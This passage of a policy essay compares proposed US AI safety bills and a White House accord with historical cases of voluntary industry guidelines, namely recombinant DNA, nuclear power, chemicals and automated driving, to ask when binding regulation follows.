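| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Would have to approve an advanced model before release |
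| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. The bills are evidence against a simple version of the argument that guidelines replace regulation, since the accord did not end the demand for legislation. However, incidents over the summer and the November elections had increased that demand, so the bills might have been even stronger without the accord. They also remain proposals. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

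In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the debate should look beyond frontier developers. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. For example, a California bill that OpenAI supports would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, which could stop a dangerous order whichever model had helped the customer.

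The resilience approach still works when an AI company breaks a promise. But hospitals and software companies cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard about, so resilience also depends on developers reporting what their models can do. The case for resilience is a good reason not to expect too much of a frontier law, but it does not justify leaving reporting voluntary.

### What separates the cases

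The four historical cases differ in who had power over the industry and what outsiders could observe.

| Case | Who could penalise a company or laboratory | What outsiders could measure | What became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH, by withdrawing grants | Results of risk experiments | Local and British rules, but no US statute on research |
| Nuclear power | The NRC under safety law; insurers through premiums | Shutdowns and other reported events | Training requirements, after a lawsuit |
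| Chemicals | The trade association, which rarely if ever did | Each plant's toxic releases | Accident rules that Congress ordered separately |
| Automated driving | Nobody, for ignoring the self-assessments | Little before 2021 | Crash reports |

The strength of a guideline does not explain which industries got binding rules. The self-assessments for automated vehicles carried no penalty, yet a binding requirement followed within four years. It helped that NHTSA already had the power to demand information. The NRC likewise already had the power to turn INPO's training standards into a rule. Neither agency had to wait for Congress to pass a new statute.

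An agency with such powers may still not use them. The NRC acted after a court ruling, and NHTSA acted after deaths and a public recommendation from crash investigators. In both cases, somebody outside the industry and the regulator showed that voluntary practice was not enough. By contrast, experiments with recombinant DNA suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared, which weakened the case for a statute and made it reasonable to leave the guidelines in place.

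The EU's Code of Practice resembles INPO working beside the NRC, because the European Commission can enforce the underlying law. US states have some comparable powers under their new laws. The White House accord looks more like early Responsible Care, because it has no public enforcer. Its position is arguably worse, since chemical plants at least had to report their pollution. A federal agency could copy the NIH by making safety practices a condition of government contracts, but the largest AI companies depend much less on federal money than university biologists did.

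Four cases cannot establish a general rule. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an agency had power, whether outsiders had data and whether an accident had occurred, can combine in eight ways, so four cases can cover at most half of the combinations. The cases are also famous and American, and it is easy to find a pattern when the outcomes are already known. Someone who chose food safety, aviation and banking might find different conditions.

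Automated driving shows that a voluntary scheme need not prevent binding rules, and Responsible Care shows that a popular scheme can last for years without reducing the pollution it was meant to control. These cases are much more useful for refuting sweeping claims than for predicting what will happen with AI, partly because AI is changing faster. NHTSA took three years and nine months to move from voluntary assessments to mandatory crash reports. If the US government took as long after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, federal reporting duties would begin in June 2027. AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive that year, according to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast.
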